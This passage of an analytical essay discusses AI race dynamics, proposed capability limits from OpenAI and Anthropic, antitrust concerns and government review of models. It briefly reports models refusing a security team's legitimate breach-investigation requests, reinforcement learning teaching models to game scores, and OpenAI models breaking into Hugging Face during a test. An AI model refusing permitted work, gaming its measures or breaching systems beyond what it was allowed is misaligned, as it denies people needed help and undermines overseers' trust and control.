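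There is good evidence that AI can do parts of this work. In an Anthropic experiment that IFP describes, Claude models spent five to seven days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar time. The human comparison group was very small, and Anthropic chose the problem. METR used a simple model of current trends to forecast that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

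It is less clear that automation is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration, according to IFP. In Epoch AI's later data, however, the top score rose about twice as fast after April as before.

But such an acceleration can have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had already begun to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. The growth of METR's task lengths sped up by 40 per cent later that year. Both changes came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, long before AI could do much research by itself.

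The form of the acceleration also matters to challengers. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks a very large part of it consists of getting more out of the same compute. A challenger benefits from such gains only when it learns about them. If AI systems produce new methods faster than followers can discover or copy them, the leader's advantage will grow even if its share of the world's chips doesn't.

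A limit on the leader's automated research would help a challenger by restricting the one process that could make the leader's advantage permanent. It would not help in this way if it also applied to the challenger, which may need automated researchers even more than the leader because it can't afford to hire as many people.

### Limits the companies would set for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had paused training and testing of its strongest models to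 work on safety and security, and that the pause had set it back against its competitors.

Its suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure on 22 November and published the company's figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's plan to limit how far AI can surpass people leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

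Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss alone would fail. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pre-training loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

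| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss is supposed to mean a better model, but a limit on how low loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is much more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit would push them to use even more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to raise their scores in unintended ways. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, checks on whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors.

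Open-weight models give some idea of how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If this holds at the frontier, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A challenger that is seven months behind and gets half its progress from copying would then need more than two years to catch up. It might catch up sooner, because the leader would improve mainly through post-training, where distillation is most useful. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit left developers with no other way to improve.

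Kaplan also said in the reply that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. The $32 billion estimate for matching the frontier assumed a final run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With a run of 10^26 and the same other assumptions, the estimate falls to about $6 billion. The strongest Claude models may be exceptions, and Anthropic spends far more than that on research, but a challenger may need a smaller training run than outsiders had thought.

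Anthropic's plan relies on law instead of an agreement between companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Regulators or licensed outside bodies could block a model's training or release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, according to Diario TI. If a leading company finished a new flagship model every six months and made no progress during the wait, it would slow to between two thirds and three quarters of its previous rate. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the company's researchers could keep working with the older model.

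Anthropic also acted on its own, postponing pre-training of its next flagship by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work, in addition to dozens who have already moved. Smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the delay, and that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing. The point about verification is fair, and a challenger can't plan around a pause that the leader can end at any time.

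### The antitrust objection

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down, because customers lose if companies jointly hold back better products. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that public support for slowing AI from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement.

An agreement among the leading companies could help or hurt a challenger. A challenger outside the agreement can keep improving while the leaders hold back. But if customers or governments start to require the safeguards the leaders have agreed on, the leaders will in effect have set the entry requirements for everyone else. OpenAI says it wants standards that allow different technical approaches and apply evenly, which would reduce this danger if the companies kept to that aim.

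A law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that follow the same legal requirement don't need to make a deal with each other. It would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down. IFP suggests that any such policy should avoid disadvantaging the more cautious companies or concentrating power in a small group of companies. A voluntary agreement could easily have both of these effects.

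### Three weeks without Fable 5

The US government briefly interrupted the leading company, Anthropic, in June 2026, when a licensing order led it to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had released one of them, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 fifteen days later (Cain, 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*).

There is little reason to think the interruption helped Moonshot catch up, despite the timing. The order restricted who could use the models and didn't require Anthropic to stop developing new ones. Moonshot must have started training K3 well before June. The withdrawal may even have slowed Chinese developers slightly, because they couldn't collect Fable 5's answers while it was unavailable.

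ChinaTalk makes a similar argument about longer delays. If copying gives Chinese developers six months of progress, and American companies hold back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from. The gap between public models may shrink at first, but the gap between all the models each side has, including unreleased ones, could stay the same or grow.

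Amodei's account of an earlier delay seems to contradict this. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and he later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Both claims can be true if they apply to different rivals. OpenAI develops its own frontier models and can keep going while Anthropic waits, whereas a follower that learns from Claude has to wait too. Release delays therefore help a close competitor more than a distant one.

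By August the government had completed a voluntary framework that gives it 30 days to review new models and test their hacking abilities before the public can use them. A month's delay is short compared with most measured lags, but it could still matter to customers who need a model immediately or need one without restrictions. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate the breach with leading American models, which refused some of its requests. According to Cain, the team downloaded and used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead.
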